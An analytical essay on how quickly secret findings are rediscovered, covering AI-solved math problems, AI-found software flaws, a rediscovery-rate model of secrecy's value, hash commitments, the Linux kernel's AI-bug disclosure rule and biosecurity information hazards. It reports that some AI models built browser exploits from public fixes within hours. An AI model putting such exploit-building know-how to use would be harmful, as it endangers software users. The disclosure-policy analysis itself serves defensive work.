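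Repeated solutions to the same problem sometimes used different arguments. After a first look that they call superficial, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of the other. If a finding is dangerous because of its method, as with differential cryptanalysis, only some of the repeated solutions would allow the same misuse.

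### Results that mathematicians hadn't published

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on withheld findings. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had already solved, with proofs that had never appeared on the internet or in any public forum. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems for up to 24 hours, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written which. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed.

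Those seven are more impressive than they look, because the organisers had already tried the problems on several leading models with a half-hour limit, and none of the models had solved any of the ten. The time mathematicians had spent on a problem did not reliably predict how hard it would be for the systems. One problem took three researchers four to five weeks in total, and one system solved it by a different approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had needed only about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a result in a paper he never published, but no system made substantial progress on it.

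Published work again made a large difference. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years, and he contributed an unpublished variant of it. He expected a good graduate student who knew his published solution to solve the variant fairly quickly, but thought anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and the first did so in less than a day.

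The seven passes show that current systems can often answer questions they are given. But every question came from a person who knew the answer, and a precise statement of what to prove is a large hint. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding the right conjectures is at least as important as proving them, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do it. If a mathematician kept both the theorem and the question to herself, a rival would have to think of the question unaided.

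*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds results for four more systems on the same ten problems. They solved four, six, seven and ten, although the score of ten includes one partial answer and comes from the paper's own grading of its own system. Each stronger system solved every problem that the weaker ones had. If each system's successes had been spread randomly across the problems, the chance of this pattern would be about 1 in 420. Much the same problems are evidently hard for all the systems.

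A stronger system can probably make any finding that a weaker one can, which makes it more useful for a laboratory to put its question to its own older models.

### Searching the same file for the same flaw

Two AI systems that correctly settle the same conjecture must agree on whether it is true, but two that search the same program for flaws can both succeed and find different ones.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether other models would find six software flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Claude Mythos Preview or that could be linked to it with high confidence. They gave three models the files containing each flaw but no hint of what it was, and each model had three tries at each flaw. Six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of these finds, Claude Opus 4.7 made one, and Kimi K2 made none. GPT-5.5 also found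 one of the six flaws while looking for another.

The models submitted 53 candidate flaws in total. Most were plausible problems in the right file, but not the flaw the model was assigned to find. GPT-5.5 found one flaw in all three tries and another in two of three, and no model found any of the other four when assigned to it. Only one flaw was found by two different models.

The comparison is hard to use because the tables list Claude Opus 4.7, but the methods section gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4, dated 14 May 2025. If the tables are right, two strong models of 2026 looked at the same files and found one flaw in common. If the identifier is right, one of the two was about a year old, and its poor result shows only that older models find less. Kimi K2 doesn't help in either case, because it is an earlier model than the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 that other researchers tested in 2026. The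 GPT-5.5 results and the total of six in 54 don't depend on which label is right.

The searches were also short, with at most 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt, and the whole experiment cost about $150. Anthropic had described a much larger search with many parallel workers and repeated tries. David and Gervais don't treat their result as a refutation of Anthropic's claims. Still, it is useful to weigh against the duplicate reports that software maintainers complain about, and it agrees with the test by Kim and colleagues, in which most of the flaws were each found by only one of seven models.

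### How similar the models' answers are

Several studies have measured how similar language models are without asking them to make discoveries. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349, to count how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasting errors. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying shared ideas. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers (50 in materials science and 52 in biology), asked for new hypotheses extending each one, and estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten answers contained.

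| Source | Task | Similarity between models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Multiple choice, 71 models | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Multiple choice, 349 models | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% by chance |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 568 forecasts, three models | Average error correlation of 0.77 | Typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |
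| Bisht and colleagues | Hypotheses in materials science | 3.6 distinct ideas from ten models | 2.9 from one model asked ten times |
| Bisht and colleagues | Hypotheses in biology | 3.1 distinct ideas from ten models | 2.6 from one model asked ten times |

According to figures from Bisht and colleagues, asking ten different models instead of one yields only about a fifth more distinct ideas. A rival using another company's model would, on average, get hypotheses much like the first laboratory's.

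But measures of this kind can exaggerate how alike the ideas are. An earlier study had described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because 25 of them seemed to produce only two metaphors when asked for one about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over dozens of other comparisons. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the earlier study's test for convergence because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original data passed two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real.

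Bisht and colleagues borrowed part of the earlier study's method, so the same objection applies to their raw similarity scores. The objection is weaker for the comparison in the table, because the single model and the ten models answered the same request.

Newer models may be less alike. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared hypotheses that models and human scientists proposed for the same papers. Hypotheses from models that reason at length before answering differed from one another, from those of simpler models and from those of the humans. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did find more similarity within companies, but it used questions with a fixed set of options, which leave much less room to differ.

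### Shared mistakes and shared discoveries

Correlation between models has the same mixed effect on secrecy as shared tools, and a simulation in another part of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests roughly how large the effect is. Simulated firms each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. If the applicants stood for hidden findings and the firms for laboratories that each find a quarter of them, 20 laboratories would together make only as many different findings as five or six independent ones. But each finding that was made would have about six finders on average, instead of the five expected under independence, because the same number of finds would be spread over fewer findings.

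Models whose errors are strongly correlated can still answer more questions between them than any one of them can alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 did worse, at 84.3%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some other model had the answer to most of those the best model missed. Someone who wants advice can't use this, because they don't know which model to believe. It does make a withheld finding harder to keep secret, because a single finder who can check answers is enough to rediscover it. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, which are much easier with a list of options than in research.

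### Which findings come back soon

A finding is most likely to be rediscovered within weeks if the question has already been posed in public, the answer can be checked quickly, and the necessary data are public. The unclonable encryption proof came close to meeting all three conditions, and so did the unpublished problems in First Proof once the organisers had supplied the questions. The conditions help only with problems the systems are able to solve. For example, 63 Erdős conjectures are still open after all the attempts in Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment.

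Quick tests let a searcher get past the obvious answers. If the dangerous hypothesis appears in only 1% of a model's answers, someone who asks 69 times has an even chance of seeing it at least once. If a program can check every answer, those 69 tries might cost a few dollars, but a biologist who needs months to test each answer would probably never reach the dangerous one.

A withheld finding is safest when it answers a question nobody has asked, but it is hard to know which questions those are. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* offers one clue. People seldom propose hypotheses of the form "this has no effect on that", and every model in the study proposed them even less often. Suppose the lock's maker hardens the pins to stop them wearing, and the withheld finding is that the hardening makes no difference. A rival's model would be less likely to suggest this than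 a hypothesis about some new effect.

AI may also be concentrating research on fewer questions. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. If that continues, more researchers will reach the same findings in fashionable, data-rich fields, and findings in neglected subjects will stay secret longer.

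A laboratory can partly check whether others are likely to have asked the question its finding answers by searching published lists of open problems, the closing sections of recent papers and the programmes of recent conferences. If the question is there, the laboratory should assume that someone has already given it to a model. If it isn't, the laboratory has some evidence about s, but none about what companies are asking their own models in private.

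### Proving an earlier discovery with a hash

Missing dates weaken most of these estimates. A laboratory can't easily show when it found a result that it kept secret. Feng and colleagues say that Google's internal logs could verify when Aletheia solved the olympiad-like problem, but outsiders would have to trust those logs.

A hash commitment solves this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files with the same string. The laboratory writes down its finding, adds a long random number, computes the hash and publishes only the string, somewhere with a reliable date. Years later it releases the file and the random number. Anyone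 can then recompute the hash and confirm that the laboratory had exactly that text on that date.

The random number stops people from confirming a guess. Without it, someone who suspected that a laboratory had settled a particular conjecture could hash likely wordings of "the conjecture is true" and "the conjecture is false" and look for a match.

David and Gervais did not test the "hash-committed" attacks among those Anthropic attributed to Mythos Preview, because outsiders could not inspect them yet. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used encryption instead in *First Proof*. They shared the project's first ten questions and kept their answers encrypted for a short time before posting them on 13 February. A hash is safer than encryption for a dangerous finding, because an encrypted file still contains the answer and a thief who gets the key can read it.

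Commitments could supply a complete list of withheld findings, including those nobody repeated, which historians of Cavendish and GCHQ never had. Suppose a laboratory commits to 40 findings at the start of 2027, and by the end of 2028 others have published nine of them, after one year on average. The findings have then spent a total of 31 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 71 years in secrecy, so λ is about 9/71, or 0.13 a year. The laboratory can safely open the nine that are already public. For the other 31, it would need an auditor whom both it and the public trust.

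The laboratory could abuse the method by committing to both "true" and "false" and later opening only the right one, so it has to account for every string it has published. A burst of new strings could also suggest a burst of findings. The laboratory could hide this by publishing one string every Monday, whether or not it has a finding to commit to.

Hashes alone won't show that two laboratories are withholding the same finding, because their files will differ in wording and in the random number, which makes the hashes differ too. An auditor who could read both files would see the match and could report the interval between their dates without disclosing the finding. This would capture silent rediscoveries, which appear in none of the public records. But a match wouldn't prove rediscovery, because the second laboratory might have stolen the finding from the first.

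## What a period of secrecy is worth

A finding's shelf life sets how long others will go without it, but the value of the delay depends on how defenders use that time. Suppose the lock trick lets burglars commit h = 2,000 extra burglaries a year, and the manufacturer needs D years to get safer locks onto people's doors. If the laboratory publishes, the extra burglaries start at once and continue until the new locks are in place, so the total harm is hD burglaries.

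Suppose instead that the laboratory tells only the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer works just as fast. At time t the trick is still secret with probability e^(−λt), where λ is the rediscovery rate, and while it is secret there are no extra burglaries. Adding up that probability over the D years gives

harm averted = h ∫₀ᴰ e^(−λt) dt = h(1 − e^(−λD)) / λ

If the defence takes one year (D = 1), secrecy averts 97% of the harm, or about 1,940 burglaries, at λ = 0.0587, the rate that corresponds to RAND's 5.7% a year. At λ = 6, a mean shelf life of two months, it averts 17%, or about 330. When the defence takes several times as long as the mean shelf life, the harm averted is close to h/λ and barely increases if the defence takes even longer.

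### When secrecy slows the defence

This overstates the value of secrecy, because a secret defence usually has fewer people working on it. Say that the defence takes D years in public and D + x years in secret. The harm under secrecy is then h(D + x), less the amount averted over that longer period. Withholding and publishing do equal harm when

x = (1 − e^(−λ(D + x))) / λ

Since x appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. With D = 1, λ = 0.0587 and x = 5.2, the exponent is 0.0587 × 6.2 = 0.364, e^(−0.364) is 0.695, and 0.305 / 0.0587 is 5.2, which matches the starting value. So withholding is worthwhile only if it delays the defence by less than about 5.2 years. At λ = 6 the limit is about 0.167 years, or two months.

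If the work divides perfectly, a defence that ten teams would finish in one year would take two teams five years. That four-year delay is just tolerable at the lower rate. A single team would take ten years, in which case the laboratory would do better to publish.

The tolerable delay is always shorter than the mean shelf life, 1/λ. At the lower rate it is less than a third as long, because the chance that burglars already have the trick grows until the defence is ready, so each extra year of delay does more harm than the one before. Each cell in the table gives the share of harm that secrecy averts if it doesn't slow the defence, followed by the delay at which that benefit disappears.

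| Time a public defence takes | Mean shelf life 17 years | Mean shelf life 1 year | Mean shelf life 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 99%; 3.0 years | 86%; 7 months | 46%; 8 weeks |
| 1 year | 97%; 5.2 years | 63%; 10 months | 17%; 2 months |
| 5 years | 87%; 10 years | 20%; 1 year | 3%; 2 months |

The yearly harm h doesn't appear in the break-even condition, so by this calculation a finding's severity affects how much the decision matters but not whether withholding is the right choice. Severity does matter when the laboratory weighs misuse against the ordinary benefits of publishing, which the calculation leaves out.

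### What the numbers assume

The boldest assumption is that the first person to rediscover the trick immediately does harm with it. Suppose only one rediscoverer in ten misuses or publishes it, and the others keep quiet or tell the manufacturer. The relevant rate is then λ/10. At λ = 6, the share of harm averted over one year rises from 17% to 75%, and the tolerable delay rises from two months to about 15 months. Estimating λ from all rediscoveries can therefore greatly understate the value of secrecy.

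Rediscoverers who publish count as harmful because burglars can use what they publish, but they do less damage than in the model because publication also brings more people to the defence. In the model, burglaries also reach their full rate on the first day, which is too pessimistic if the first rediscoverer is one burglar who tells nobody.

Theft and leaks have the opposite effect, because they also end secrecy and their rate must be added to λ. If the laboratory has a 10% chance each year of losing the secret this way, the total rate in the first example rises from 0.0587 to 0.164, and the tolerable delay falls from 5.2 years to 2.9.

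A growing rediscovery rate matters much more when the defence takes longer. If λ starts at 0.0587 and doubles every four months, secrecy still averts 94% of the harm when the defence takes a year. When the defence takes five years, secrecy averts 30% of the harm, compared with 87% if λ stays constant.

Finally, the manufacturer has to be working on the locks. If the laboratory does nothing with the finding, the defence starts only when somebody notices the burglaries. Secrecy then postpones the harm without reducing it, and may well increase it, because the burglars have a head start. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks through unknown software flaws went on for 312 days on average before the flaw became public. With a head start that long and a defence that takes a year, the eventual harm is about 1.85h, compared with 1h for publishing on the first day.

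### "Someone will find it anyway"

Whether "someone will find it anyway" is a good reason to publish depends on how soon someone is likely to find it. Secrecy averts 97% of a year's harm if the rate of independent rediscovery is λ = 0.0587 per year, but only 17% if λ = 6.

The value of secrecy also depends on who is likely to misuse the finding. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition doesn't cover someone who rediscovers a result alone. Lewis and colleagues fill that gap by asking who the likely misusers are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, an easily found result can be safe to share, since they probably have it or soon will. If they are many and unskilled,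 publishing even an easy result is risky, because most of them would never work it out themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion about AI research. They argue that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A burglar with no interest in metallurgy would be in that zone. Even if a metallurgist will "find it anyway", we can't tell from that when the burglar would.

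Shevlane and Dafoe go further and say that a researcher should disregard the prospect that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Shevlane and Dafoe still accept one related reason to publish, which is the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves or get it from each other.

The rule makes sense if much of λ comes from people using the same argument. Suppose λ is 6, and nine-tenths of it comes from laboratories that would publish because they expect the others to. If one of them keeps the finding secret for a year while the others publish, that averts 17% of the harm. If they all keep it secret, λ falls to 0.6 and a year's secrecy averts 75%.

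In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile. Their work showed that others could build such a model, but they were also the ones who released it. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by comparing it with the month or so for which software flaws are commonly kept secret.

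A laboratory acting alone can't rely entirely on Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, though. In 1939 Szilard's friends had agreed to keep quiet about neutrons, but once Joliot refused, their silence could not keep the research secret. If a rival is about to publish a finding, one laboratory can't keep it secret by withholding its own paper, even if the whole field ought to withhold it. The rule is better suited to journals, funders and groups of companies, which can change what others do.

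### The better argument for publishing

The case for publishing is much stronger when it rests on what defenders don't know. While a finding is secret, attackers keep searching, and defenders have no reason to protect themselves. An attacker may also have already made the same finding, especially if it was easy to make.

Let π be the chance that a misuser already has the result on the day the laboratory finds it. Secrecy prevents no harm in that case, so the harm averted and the right-hand side of the break-even condition are both multiplied by 1 − π. With π at one half, a one-year defence and λ = 0.0587, the tolerable delay falls from 5.2 years to about 11 months. A low rediscovery rate is therefore weak grounds for a long delay if the laboratory may not have been first.

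Publishing can also let people protect themselves before there is a fix. Householders who hear of the lock trick can fit a bolt, and users of a flawed program can often switch off the part that contains the flaw.

### How fast software gets fixed

D has been measured for software. The Zero Day Initiative passes flaws from outside researchers to software makers, gives the makers 120 days to fix them, and publishes the dates. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 of its notices and found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Chrome is quicker, with quarterly or yearly medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and of 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system.

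Those medians include only fixed flaws. Many flaws are never fixed, especially when a finder sends large numbers of them to maintainers who didn't ask for reports.

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's human researchers, selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automatic testing that owners build into their work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
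| syzbot, automatic reports on the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, in bulk, after a security firm's review | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, in bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, in bulk, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in what they search and in the severity, age and validity of their reports, so the delivery method may not explain the gap. Some of the unfixed reports were probably also recent. Still, across all the bulk programmes they counted, maintainers had fixed between 5% and 26% of reports. For most of those flaws nobody yet knows D, and an embargo that lasts until there is a fix may never end.

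Users then have to install the fix. In companies, an update to ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Secrecy can't cover this period, because attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview built browser attacks from public fixes within hours, and that the open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox using only what was public when each came out. An embargo can therefore protect users only until the fix appears, and the period after that is often longer.

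### The Linux rule and the Samba exception

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware, and thought that handling them on a private list wasted everyone's time. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now includes this rule. The reason given is that several researchers tend to find these bugs at once, often on the same day. Finders must not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but should mention that they have one so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

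For other bugs, the kernel's developers still allow a short embargo once they have a fix. It normally lasts up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and exists only so that companies can test the fix and release it together.

Joshua Peisach (2026) objected in *Documentation*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, that few people know about any particular flaw in open code, even though anyone can look for one, and that a public report draws attention to it. Willy Tarreau (2026), the developer who was drafting the new text, replied in the same discussion, in *Documentation*, that the kernel team had seen about one duplicate a day in the previous week. He had also asked an AI model on his own machine to look for a certain class of bug in all the networking code, and without a hint it found one that others had recently published.

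Tarreau argued that a flaw found with a language model can be found again with one, and the duplicate reports he described support him. But those reports come only from people who report the flaws they find. The rule matters most if attackers are finding the same flaws just as fast, which nobody has measured. Tarreau thought that criminals were "probably already playing with" such flaws, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication hasn't risen since 2022.

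Even so, the rule does less harm to the kernel than it would to most projects, because kernel developers can merge a fix within days. Suppose a public fix takes ten days and a hostile finder turns up after ten days on average. Withholding the flaw is then worthwhile only if it delays the fix by less than about eight days. In the earlier debate over embargoes, Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that keeping a flaw private takes work and can itself delay the fix. ROI AI, the company that had seen no duplicates, disagreed. It thought public reports put pressure on developers and help attackers.

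The ban on publishing reproducers is a sensible compromise between the two. It withholds what an unskilled attacker needs most, which a developer can still get by asking. Tarreau expected it to slow down beginners who run other people's attack code, but not serious criminals. Those beginners are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

The Samba developer Douglas Bagnall saw as many duplicates as anyone, but argued for keeping coordinated fixes even if the flaws can't be kept secret beforehand. He reasoned that language models make it easier to build an attack from a fix or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time, at least as protection against opportunistic attackers with little skill. He also thought the value of coordination might depend on how people run the software. Some of his colleagues seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to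 one large system, while their own computers update small programs without asking. He wrote that Samba would "muddle along more or less as before".

### Keeping flaws to use them

Governments that hoard flaws weigh secrecy differently because they want to use the flaws rather than prepare a defence. Ablon and Bogart say the debate is about overlap. Keeping flaws private achieves little if rival governments hold the same ones, but a small overlap might justify it. Since outsiders found only 5.7% of the private stockpile in a typical year, they thought that disclosure might bring only modest protection and that secrecy could be reasonable for an organisation that both defends and attacks. Clary read the study as a sign that American agencies might be "stockpiling just enough".

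At that rate, an agency with 100 flaws should expect outsiders to find about six of them in the next year. Whether it should keep the flaws secret depends on whether what it learns by using all 100 outweighs the harm from any of those six that hostile outsiders find.

Clary also noted that the study leaves out theft, and the theft of American hacking tools was widely reported in 2017. A thief would take many flaws at once, so holding a large collection doesn't average out this risk.

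Errata Security (2017), a security blog, disputed the idea that the US government stockpiles flaws. It claimed that the government mostly buys flaws it has an immediate use for, and uses almost all of them within six months. It offered no evidence, saying that the subject is top secret. If it is right, the government gains little from a flaw's long average life, and could get most of the value from a flaw before reporting it to the maker. A critic quoted in Dark Reading's *To Stockpile or Not to Stockpile Zero-Days?* wanted a similar policy, arguing that disclosure after a limited period would destroy a flaw's value as a weapon for everyone, including criminals, without the need for a treaty.

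### Why biology is different

Shevlane and Dafoe think that software flaws are an unusually good case for disclosure, and that AI researchers borrowed the argument for disclosing them without checking whether it fits AI. Programmers can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers are also likely to find the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

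Even locks don't meet those conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and apartment buildings use, and wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Fixing the weakness would have meant replacing the locks in each building.

In biology, a defence may need a new drug or vaccine, then trials, manufacture and distribution, and for some viruses it may never come. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV, which still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. When no defence is possible, D is infinite and the harm averted is h/λ, the harm that would occur over one mean shelf life. This is the clearest case for withholding, because defenders couldn't have used the finding. It is also the case in which a growing rediscovery rate reduces the value of secrecy most.

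For most biological findings, a defence is probably possible but slow to develop, and secrecy can do real harm. Lewis and colleagues argue that the discoverers of the supposedly new botulinum toxin severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment by withholding its genetic sequence. They think the worst case is a terror weapon that would be hard to spread widely, and they lean towards at least limited disclosure.

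Lewis and colleagues weigh a 2001 paper on mousepox differently. Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers published a result that raised fears about vaccines against smallpox, a related virus. Because the worst case was a threat to civilisation, Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for disclosure had to be stronger. That seems to conflict with the formula, in which h cancels out, but a laboratory that withholds a result keeps the option of publishing later if withholding turns out to be a mistake, whereas publication can't be undone. This option is worth more when the possible harm is worse, particularly when the laboratory is guessing at both λ and D.

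The Australian government leaned towards publication because it worried that another group might do something similar with a contagious virus, not realising what they could create. The model leaves out this reason. Someone who rediscovers a result by accident can be dangerous without meaning any harm, and a warning might stop them. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. There were stories of other researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it, which would have left the next group without a warning.

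Drawing attention to a danger can make it worse. Lewis and colleagues recount that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme. People can also learn which paper to read from a public row over whether to publish it. Trying to prove that a danger is real can also add to it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises people who find a weakness in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, and to leave any laboratory demonstration to professionals working in secure conditions.

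Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing a hazard in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, which usually means telling some people and not others. This can greatly reduce the expected harm. Suppose that λ is 0.0587 and that a defence takes one year if the finder publishes, for an expected harm of 1h. If the finder tells nobody and works alone, the defence takes seven years and the expected harm rises to 1.26h. If the finder tells twenty trusted groups, the defence might take two years. Even if telling them creates a 10% chance of a leak each year, the expected harm is about 0.3h.
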